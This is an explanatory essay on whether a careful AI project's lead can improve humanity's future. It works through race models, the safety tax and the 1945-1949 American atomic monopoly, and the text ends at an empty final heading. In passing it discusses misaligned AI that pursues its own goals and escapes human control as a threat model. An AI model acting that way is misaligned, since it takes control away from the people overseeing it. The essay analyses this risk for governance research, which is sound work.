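# Whether a careful AI project's lead can improve humanity's long-run future

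## What a lead is and how it could matter

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than today's. Some of the people who run these companies think that such systems could escape human control or give dangerous powers to whoever uses them. One hope is that the developer furthest ahead will be a careful project, meaning one that is willing to give up speed, money or position to lower the risk of catastrophe. Its lead, which is the time its nearest rival would need to reach the project's present capability, might let it take precautions that a developer in a close race could not.

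Suppose a careful project is six months ahead of its rivals. Its researchers have tested their newest system and believe the next one may be dangerous, because it might pursue goals of its own and they have no reliable way to check. The project can continue, which keeps its lead but risks the accident its researchers fear. It can slow down and spend the six months on safety, but a rival may then build the same system with less care. Or it can share its work, for example by giving competitors its safety methods or giving the system to a few outsiders who can prepare for what is coming, though this may help competitors catch up.

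Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a milder version of this choice in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company kept its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could repair their own code first. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests new models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release something similar within six to 18 months. But an unnamed source said that OpenAI was already finalising a comparable model for its own restricted release. The parallel is also loose because Anthropic held back a release but continued development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that more powerful models would come "from us and from others".

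### The other terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but in a transformative one it could mean people permanently lose control of the system.

The safety tax is the extra time, money or lost capability that comes with building a system safely. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, which treats the two names as equivalent, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the tax and finding methods that reduce it. A lead mainly helps with paying it. If a reckless developer needs 12 months to build some system and a careful one needs 16, the tax is four months. A careful project with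 a six-month lead can absorb that delay and still finish first, while one with a two-month lead would finish two months late. In practice, nobody knows the size of the tax in advance.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, compared it to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". This matters because a lead is an amount of time, while danger depends on capability. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster, six months would hold five years' worth of progress at the old pace, so a modest lead in time would become an enormous lead in capability. But if the leader stopped to work on safety, a rival in the middle of its own explosion would close the gap in capability just as fast.

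### Why the source of a lead matters

Two leads of equal length can differ in value, depending on how the gap arose. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI strategy, has argued for this reason that the size of a lead is a poor thing to forecast or aim for by itself. To illustrate, the invented numbers below give the months from now until each developer could build a dangerous system.

| Case | Leader could build it | Nearest rival could build it | Lead |
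|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Rivals slow down | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Leader speeds up, rivals follow | 18 | 24 | 6 |

A lead can reach 12 months because the leader speeds up or because its rivals slow down. The rivals can build the dangerous system after 30 months if the leader speeds up, and after 36 if they slow down. The extra six months give alignment researchers everywhere more time to work and governments more time to write rules. But speeding up lets the leader study nearly dangerous systems from month 18, and safety researchers probably learn more from those than from weaker ones. All of this assumes that the leader doesn't build the dangerous system once it can.

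In the bottom row, rivals speed up too, because the leader's progress shows them what works or frightens them into spending more. The lead returns to six months, and everyone reaches dangerous systems six months earlier. The case for making a careful project faster therefore depends heavily on how closely its rivals follow. Stein-Perlman also distinguishes the lead that outsiders can observe today from the lead at the end, when dangerous systems are near. Only the lead at the end gives a project time for the extra safety work those systems need (the safety tax), and a project that uses up its head start too early will not have that time.

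### The chain of conditions

For a lead to improve the outcome, six things have to go right:

1. The lead exists, and its holder knows that it does.
2. It survives theft and imitation.
3. The holder spends it on safety.
4. The time buys enough safety.
5. Rivals change what they do, or at least do not undo the gain.
6. The people who hold the lead use it well.

It can be hard to tell whether a project has a lead. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, yet some observers had seen no notable difference between the two models. A lead can also vanish quickly. A rival may steal the leading model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. It may also train its own model on the leading model's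 answers, a method called distillation. Amodei wants stronger protection against both, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A project with a lead also faces the temptation to use the months it has gained for something else. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and investors with that much money at stake want products.

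People disagree about how much extra time would improve safety. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, if developers used it to advance alignment. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. He expects this to hold even if AI systems speed up the safety research. Both claims could be true, because a risk can fall a lot and still be far too high. Neither man offers a measurement. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

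People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this may make the situation look worse than it is. In his example, two countries each choose whether to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country builds it alone, 60% if its competitor gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is certain to rush, the first country does better to rush too, because the risk is ten points lower and it will run the world if things go well. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 points of risk, and a bigger share of power may well not be worth that.

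The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which both players rush and one in which both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The outcome depends partly on what each player expects the other to do, so visible restraint by a leader could encourage a rival to hold back too. It would have little effect on a rival who thinks the danger is imaginary, and Carlsmith accepts that such a rival may rush regardless.

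The chance that all six conditions hold can be low even when each looks likely. For illustration, if each had an 80% probability, the chance that all six hold would be about 26% (0.8⁶). At 90% each it would be 53%, and at 50% each it would be under 2%.

This arithmetic makes the simplifying assumption that the conditions are independent. A project whose management takes the danger seriously is more likely to guard its model against thieves, more likely to spend the lead on safety, and perhaps more likely to behave decently with the power that follows. If half of all possible leading projects are like this and have a 95% chance of meeting each condition, while the other half are careless and have a 65% chance, each condition still holds 80% of the time on average, but the chance that all of them hold rises to about 41%. Dependence can also lower the figure. A longer lead might scare rivals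 into stealing more or testing less, so that meeting one condition makes another more likely to fail.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky explains why he distrusts this kind of estimate. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, where Silver's numbers implied 25%. Yudkowsky argues that people forget to assume the earlier stages succeeded when they judge a later one, and that they overlook other routes to the same end. He adds that they avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list of stages drives any estimate towards zero. Some readers objected that he had only shown how to do the exercise badly. One recalled that the best forecasters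 in a large prediction tournament routinely broke questions into stages.

The future could also go well because alignment turns out to be easy, or because governments slow every developer at once. The 26% is therefore only the chance that one mechanism works, given made-up inputs, and is little guide to humanity's overall prospects. A link can also hold partially, since a lead that gives a project time for only half the safety research it wanted may still prevent some accidents. The list is more useful for locating disagreements, because two people who both call a lead worthless may doubt different links.

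### Two meanings of a better outcome

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two ways an outcome can be better, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent loss of control, that would leave the future with roughly zero value. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

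In an illustration, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which he says is close to his own views. Removing every risk of catastrophe would then gain 2% of the best feasible value, because it would add 20 percentage points of probability to a future worth 10% of the best. Raising Flourishing to its maximum would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the low figure for Flourishing, a philosophical judgement that many people would reject. If Flourishing were 60%, the two gains would be 12% and 32%, a ratio of less than three. MacAskill also concedes that Flourishing is probably harder to improve than Surviving, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view.

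This distinction matters because a lead could improve one measure while worsening the other. Suppose a long lead raises Surviving from 80% to 90%, because the leader has time to be careful, but lowers Flourishing from 10% to 8%, because a few people end up deciding too much. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe would welcome this lead. Someone who accepts MacAskill's way of counting would not, because multiplying the two gives 8% without the lead and 7.2% with it.

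### The main positions

Some think a careful leader is valuable because the danger depends on how developers build AI, so it matters who is in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's founding strategy in these terms, as an attempt to succeed commercially while getting companies to compete on safety, though he now also wants the whole industry to slow down. Others reply that no company's lead is long enough. Lifland thinks even the United States' lead over China is far shorter than the many years required, and Carlsmith points out that a developer "burning a lead" (slowing down to work on safety while rivals catch up) gets only as much time as the length of its lead.

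Another worry is that a large lead is itself dangerous, because it puts too much power in too few hands. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 would spread power across more companies and countries. Some also think that joining the race makes it worse, even with good intentions, because each serious new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Carlsmith partly agrees, noting that if everyone races ahead, even to gain a lead they intend to use for safety, nobody may end up with much of a lead.

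## A 2013 model of a race with a leader

Economists use simple mathematical models of races to work out how competitors behave when hurrying brings both an advantage and a danger. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, presents such a model for AI. The model bears on how careful a leader can be without losing the race and how its rivals respond.

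The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. A team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety of 0.2, for a score of 0.5, but its AI would then have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

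The ceiling µ determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, whatever the value of µ. That point outweighs any possible difference in skill if µ is 0.5, but rarely changes who wins if µ is 10.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is what a team loses by coming second, divided by what it loses in a disaster, so it depends as much on fear of disaster as on hatred of the rival. A team that thinks it would lose ten times as much in a disaster as by coming second has an enmity of 0.1, however much it dislikes its rival.

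### When everyone can see the lead

In the public case, every team knows every team's capability. If the best team leads the next best by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for the second team only when s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s being larger than Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, or at the maximum of 1 if Δ/e is more than 1, without tempting its rival to overtake.

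With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

Δ measures a lead in capability, but it can be roughly converted into time. With a lead of 1, the leader can take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none, so Δ is roughly the lead time divided by the delay from full precautions (the full safety tax). If full precautions add ten months, a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend only those three months on safety. At 0.5 it can spend six, because its rival would rather come second than win by taking a much bigger gamble.

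Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity enters this calculation. A leader with no interest in winning for its own sake faces the same limit, since any more caution would let a less careful rival win. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous it is to cut corners. A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary will take no precautions, and the leader can then win only if its own safety is below Δ, as if the rival's enmity were 1. So a careful project may gain more from convincing its nearest rival that the danger is real than from taking more care itself.

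These results describe a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. A leader that could bind itself in advance might do better. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, a rival that believed the leader's promise to take full precautions would overtake it with a safety just below 0.7. The risk of disaster would then be about 30%, compared with 70% in the equilibrium. A leader that cared only about avoiding disaster would prefer to lose this way. But once the rival had settled on that level of safety, the leader could reduce its own precautions slightly and win. A rival that expected this would cut its precautions further, and the two would move back towards the equilibrium.

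### When teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for two cases with less information. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build.

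With no information, every team makes the same choice and wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to the team. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

In the private case, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1). With two teams (n = 2) and an enmity of 1 (e = 1), that is half its capability. Weaker teams take more risk, because a strong team will probably win even if it is careful. All these safety levels are capped at 1.

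Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the total risk of disaster:

| Case | Total risk | Range where the formula holds |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1 − µ/(en) | µ below en |
| Private | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | µ up to en − e + 1 |
| Public | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | µ up to e |

In the public case, when µ is above e, the formula gains an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ]. At an enmity of 1 the results are:

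| Teams | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams learn when cutting corners is likely to help them win. With two teams and µ = 2, a team that knows nothing about capabilities expects a small cut in safety to change the result too rarely to justify the danger, so both teams take every precaution. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones start to take fewer precautions. A disaster in the private case requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak, and the probability of this shrinks as 1/µⁿ. In the public case, a disaster can happen whenever the top two teams are close, since even two excellent teams will abandon all precautions if they know they are equal. The probability that the top two are close shrinks only as 1/µ.

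The ranking of the public and private cases can reverse when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78% in the private case and 67% in the public one. Having no information remains safest, at 50%. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could control very precisely what teams know, and add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that would lower enmity.

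More teams usually raise the risk because they narrow the average gap between the best two, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams. Five teams with µ = 2 therefore have an average lead of one third, the same as two teams with µ = 1, and almost the same risk in the public case. In the private case, more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal. At µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

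The table assumes an enmity (e) of 1, the worst case the model allows. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, lowering enmity to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67% to about 10%. Using these numbers as a forecast would require knowing e, which nobody has measured.

### Luck, and losers who can cause a disaster

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny change in safety can change who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Their parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably better performance brings victory. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time at m = 1 and 82% at m = 5. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the 2013 formula, Δ/e.

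When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so both states are careful. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer to let the states see each other's capabilities, because a state that knows it is far behind gives up and one that is close sees little point in taking risks. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information. The 2013 warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races where a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

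Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proof, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that an unproven claim to a lead can make a rival hurry. It is weaker evidence about precautions, since the main American response was to build more missiles.

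The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real competitors test dangerous systems during the race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices count for up to half of overall safety. The risk rises as the loser's share grows, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and because the loser tends to have taken fewer precautions. The researchers also let states differ in how much they fear disaster. Even a state that fears it more becomes less careful when its rival is reckless, which is discouraging for a careful project that hopes its own standards will determine the outcome.

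### Races that unfold over time

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) instead lets two states deploy a technology before they understand it, or wait while they learn to use it more safely. The state that is behind may catch up during the wait.

This can reverse the rule that a bigger lead means less danger. The state that is behind waits if the two are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of success, and a clear lead is then safer than a tie. But a hostile state that is only somewhat behind may deploy what it has, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can compete with a system it understands better, so the shared risk falls. A moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival could therefore be worse than no lead or a very long one. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the second team never wins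 or deploys anything, and its recklessness matters only as a threat to the leader.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a risky technology safer can backfire, because it may persuade states to deploy something they had been too afraid to use. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder version of this effect in a model of three AI companies. Each divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. A leader that gives away its safety methods would probably lose some of the benefit in this way.

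The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons are more informative than the probabilities themselves. With two companies the probability is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. Halving the importance of arriving early cuts the three-company figure to 49%, which supports the point about decisiveness. A common speed limit, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lower it to 6%. A single company that slowed to the same pace would reduce it much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan's companies start level, however, so the model is better at showing what erodes a lead than how a company would use one it already had.

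Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do allow for an existing leader. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

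The result depends on how dangerous it is to race past the threshold. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium and racing at full speed forever is not. Between these two values, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example inside the middle range, at a hazard of 0.9, where the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader does best to slow down and let the rival catch up, and both then stay safe. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down until it catches up earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race. A project willing to give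 up a little profit would slow down instead, although against such a rival this would only postpone the danger.

If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader never pauses, because it would give up too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to disaster in the meantime. A profit-seeking leader is therefore more likely to use its lead for safety if it starts early.

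Secrecy is harmful in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating on a safe pace more attractive. The 2013 model gives the opposite result because its teams move only once, so they can use information to decide when to cut corners, but not to notice and respond to a rival that speeds up. AI companies release new models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the newer result probably fits them better, at least until one system is powerful enough to end the race.

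Other recent models disagree about whether fear of disaster can slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on whether players wait or deploy, because it enters everyone's payoff identically and cancels out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a frontrunner and a laggard, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise see a problem of trust between states that would both prefer restraint. Much of this disagreement depends on whether waiting lowers the risk. If a disaster is equally likely no matter who deploys or when, fear gives nobody a reason to wait. In the 2013 model, a team's own precautions do change the odds, so a worse disaster lowers e and makes the leader more careful.

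A lead may also have uses other than slowing down. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Both sides keep the bargain out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. The 2013 model does not include such bargains, and it ends when the first AI is built. It treats a success at that point as final, although in reality a second team could build a dangerous system a few months later. The model therefore leaves out anything the winner might do to prevent this, and any harm the winner might do with its new power.

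## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The period is a rare completed example of a country deciding how to use its lead in a very dangerous technology. American officials offered to trade the monopoly for an international agreement, but they kept building bombs in the meantime. Some also hoped the monopoly would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the period for lessons about AI, partly because influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's lead.

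### A lead of unknown length

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

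These estimates implied different policies. A government that expected a 20-year lead could negotiate slowly and insist on cautious terms. If the lead was only four years, each year of talks used up a quarter of it. The American offer to give up the monopoly also lost value as the Soviet Union came closer to building its own bomb.

Soviet espionage shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists closely copied for their first test. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them one or two years, so the monopoly might otherwise have lasted five or six. Better security could not have hidden that the weapon worked, because the United States had used it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet government sped up its own programme after the bombings.

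The United States also had few bombs for most of this time, and it turned its lead in knowledge into a large arsenal only as that lead was running out. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 at the end of 1948 and 170 at the end of 1949.

### The offer of international control

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks before an arms race began, but Roosevelt did not take his advice. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed an agreement in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then accept United Nations (UN) inspections while exchanging information about raw materials and factories. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a version of this plan in December. He had been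 more hawkish, but had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write, was more ambitious. It argued that inspections alone could not prevent cheating, and proposed that a UN body own the world's supply of bomb materials and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still operate power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the report wrongly treated as unusable in a bomb. The UN body would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed.

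Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, toughened the plan before presenting it in June. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | A UN body runs them, along with all mining and refining | A UN body runs them, but private firms mine and refine | States agree not to make or use atomic weapons |
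| Early steps | The UN sets up the new body, then the United States hands over its bombs and plants in phases | The Soviet Union reveals its resources | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| If a country cheats | Other countries have plants on their own soil | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, with no veto | Penalties under national laws, with the veto kept |

The veto in the table is the power of each permanent member of the UN Security Council to block action. Baruch made removing it a central demand. Zaidi and Dafoe think this demand was probably worthless, because the only real response to a serious violation was the threat of war.

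The order of the steps mattered more, because each side asked the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have given up secrets at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later and could have abandoned the process with little to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". A forum post, *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026), compares the American half of the bargain to a "pinky promise". Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone had shown that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

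In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended the plan's chances of adoption.

### Was agreement possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, any one of which would have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, American officials had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda. Soviet officials also wanted good publicity, and hoped to learn about the American programme. If this is right, fairer terms in June 1946 would not have changed the result.

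Historians disagree about Baruch's intentions. Shane Maddock sees the plan as deliberate propaganda. Others suggest that Baruch wanted credit as its author, protection for the United States if the Soviets cheated, or a role for private industry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* treats the proposal as a serious attempt at international control.

The more hopeful view is that an agreement was possible earlier. If Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice, the United States would have made its offer before it had a working bomb, so the offer could not have looked like an attempt to preserve an advantage. But the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb. The question remains open partly because, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

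### Threats

Some people wanted to use the monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. In January 1946 Groves argued that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviet Union to withdraw its forces from Berlin and eastern Germany, and destroy its cities if it refused.

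None of this became policy, and it might not have worked. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 although it had no atomic bomb. In May 1949 a military review led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would neither bring surrender by itself nor seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The monopoly therefore fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

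### The modern case for a national lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States needs a long lead over China in AI, partly for safety. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. He thinks that with a two-month lead, fear of China would push the United States through an intelligence explosion without a pause. With a two-year lead, it could use part of the lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research.

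Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that two governments that understood the danger would still be tempted to race ahead, because they would also know that falling a few months behind could be permanent. He wants the United States to take the lead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons, an arrangement backed by American military power. He calls this the only path shown to work.

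The history gives this argument limited support. The agreement that Washington sought during its monopoly failed. The United States later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union, but it opened for signature in 1968, 19 years after the monopoly ended, and by then Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. Aschenbrenner's warning about espionage fits the record better. He expects China to match American AI by stealing its methods unless the companies greatly improve their security.

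Katzke and Futerman's reply starts from the assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other state and that governments know this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. If the United States failed to keep out spies, China could keep pace and the lead would shrink, but keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

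They add that an advantage large enough to defeat every other military probably requires extremely fast progress, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of the AI system. They also warn that the few people who controlled the system could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad, so a race meant to protect democracy could end up destroying democracy.

The atomic case supports the argument's claim about spying more than its claim about war. The Soviet Union stole secrets and built its own bomb, but did not attack American laboratories. However, it had little ability to do so, and a few dozen American bombs were much less frightening than the superintelligence in the argument.

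In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building is the better choice. But if an agreement with inspections, even imperfect ones, lowered the 20% to below 10%, holding back would be better.

They also assign values to the outcomes of a stag hunt like Carlsmith's. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine. This result depends on racing alone being worth only 2, and much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about that number. Someone who expected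 the winner to control superintelligence safely and use it well might put it above 10, and racing would then be better whatever the rival did.

Inspections can also fail because they may reveal more than a country can safely let a rival know, which is what made Baruch's survey unattractive. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, since it would need huge data centres that rivals could see anyway. They accept that control would become harder if developers learned to use smaller or scattered facilities.

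### How the two arguments have fared

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his political ones. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to treat AI as a matter of national survival, but it has loosened export controls and allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

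*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that Aschenbrenner never made clear how a lead would produce a safety regime. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it without intolerable harm. It would also have to want a safety regime, and according to the paper there is little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on a national lead, because the government holding the lead may not be careful.

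Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, assess a national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in (bad values or rulers that become very hard to replace) as high, but the risk of misuse by outsiders as low, since one central project could keep dangerous systems from spreading. On these ratings, which are their own judgements, a monopoly might reduce misuse by outsiders but would leave the other three risks unsolved.

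Recent events have not clearly proved Katzke and Futerman right either. Rendall and colleagues build on their argument, but doubt that policymakers take superintelligence seriously enough to start a war over it. They add that China does not yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could persuade China to start. Governments that ignore the danger are less likely to attack each other's data centres, but also have less reason to sign a treaty.

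### How AI differs from the bomb

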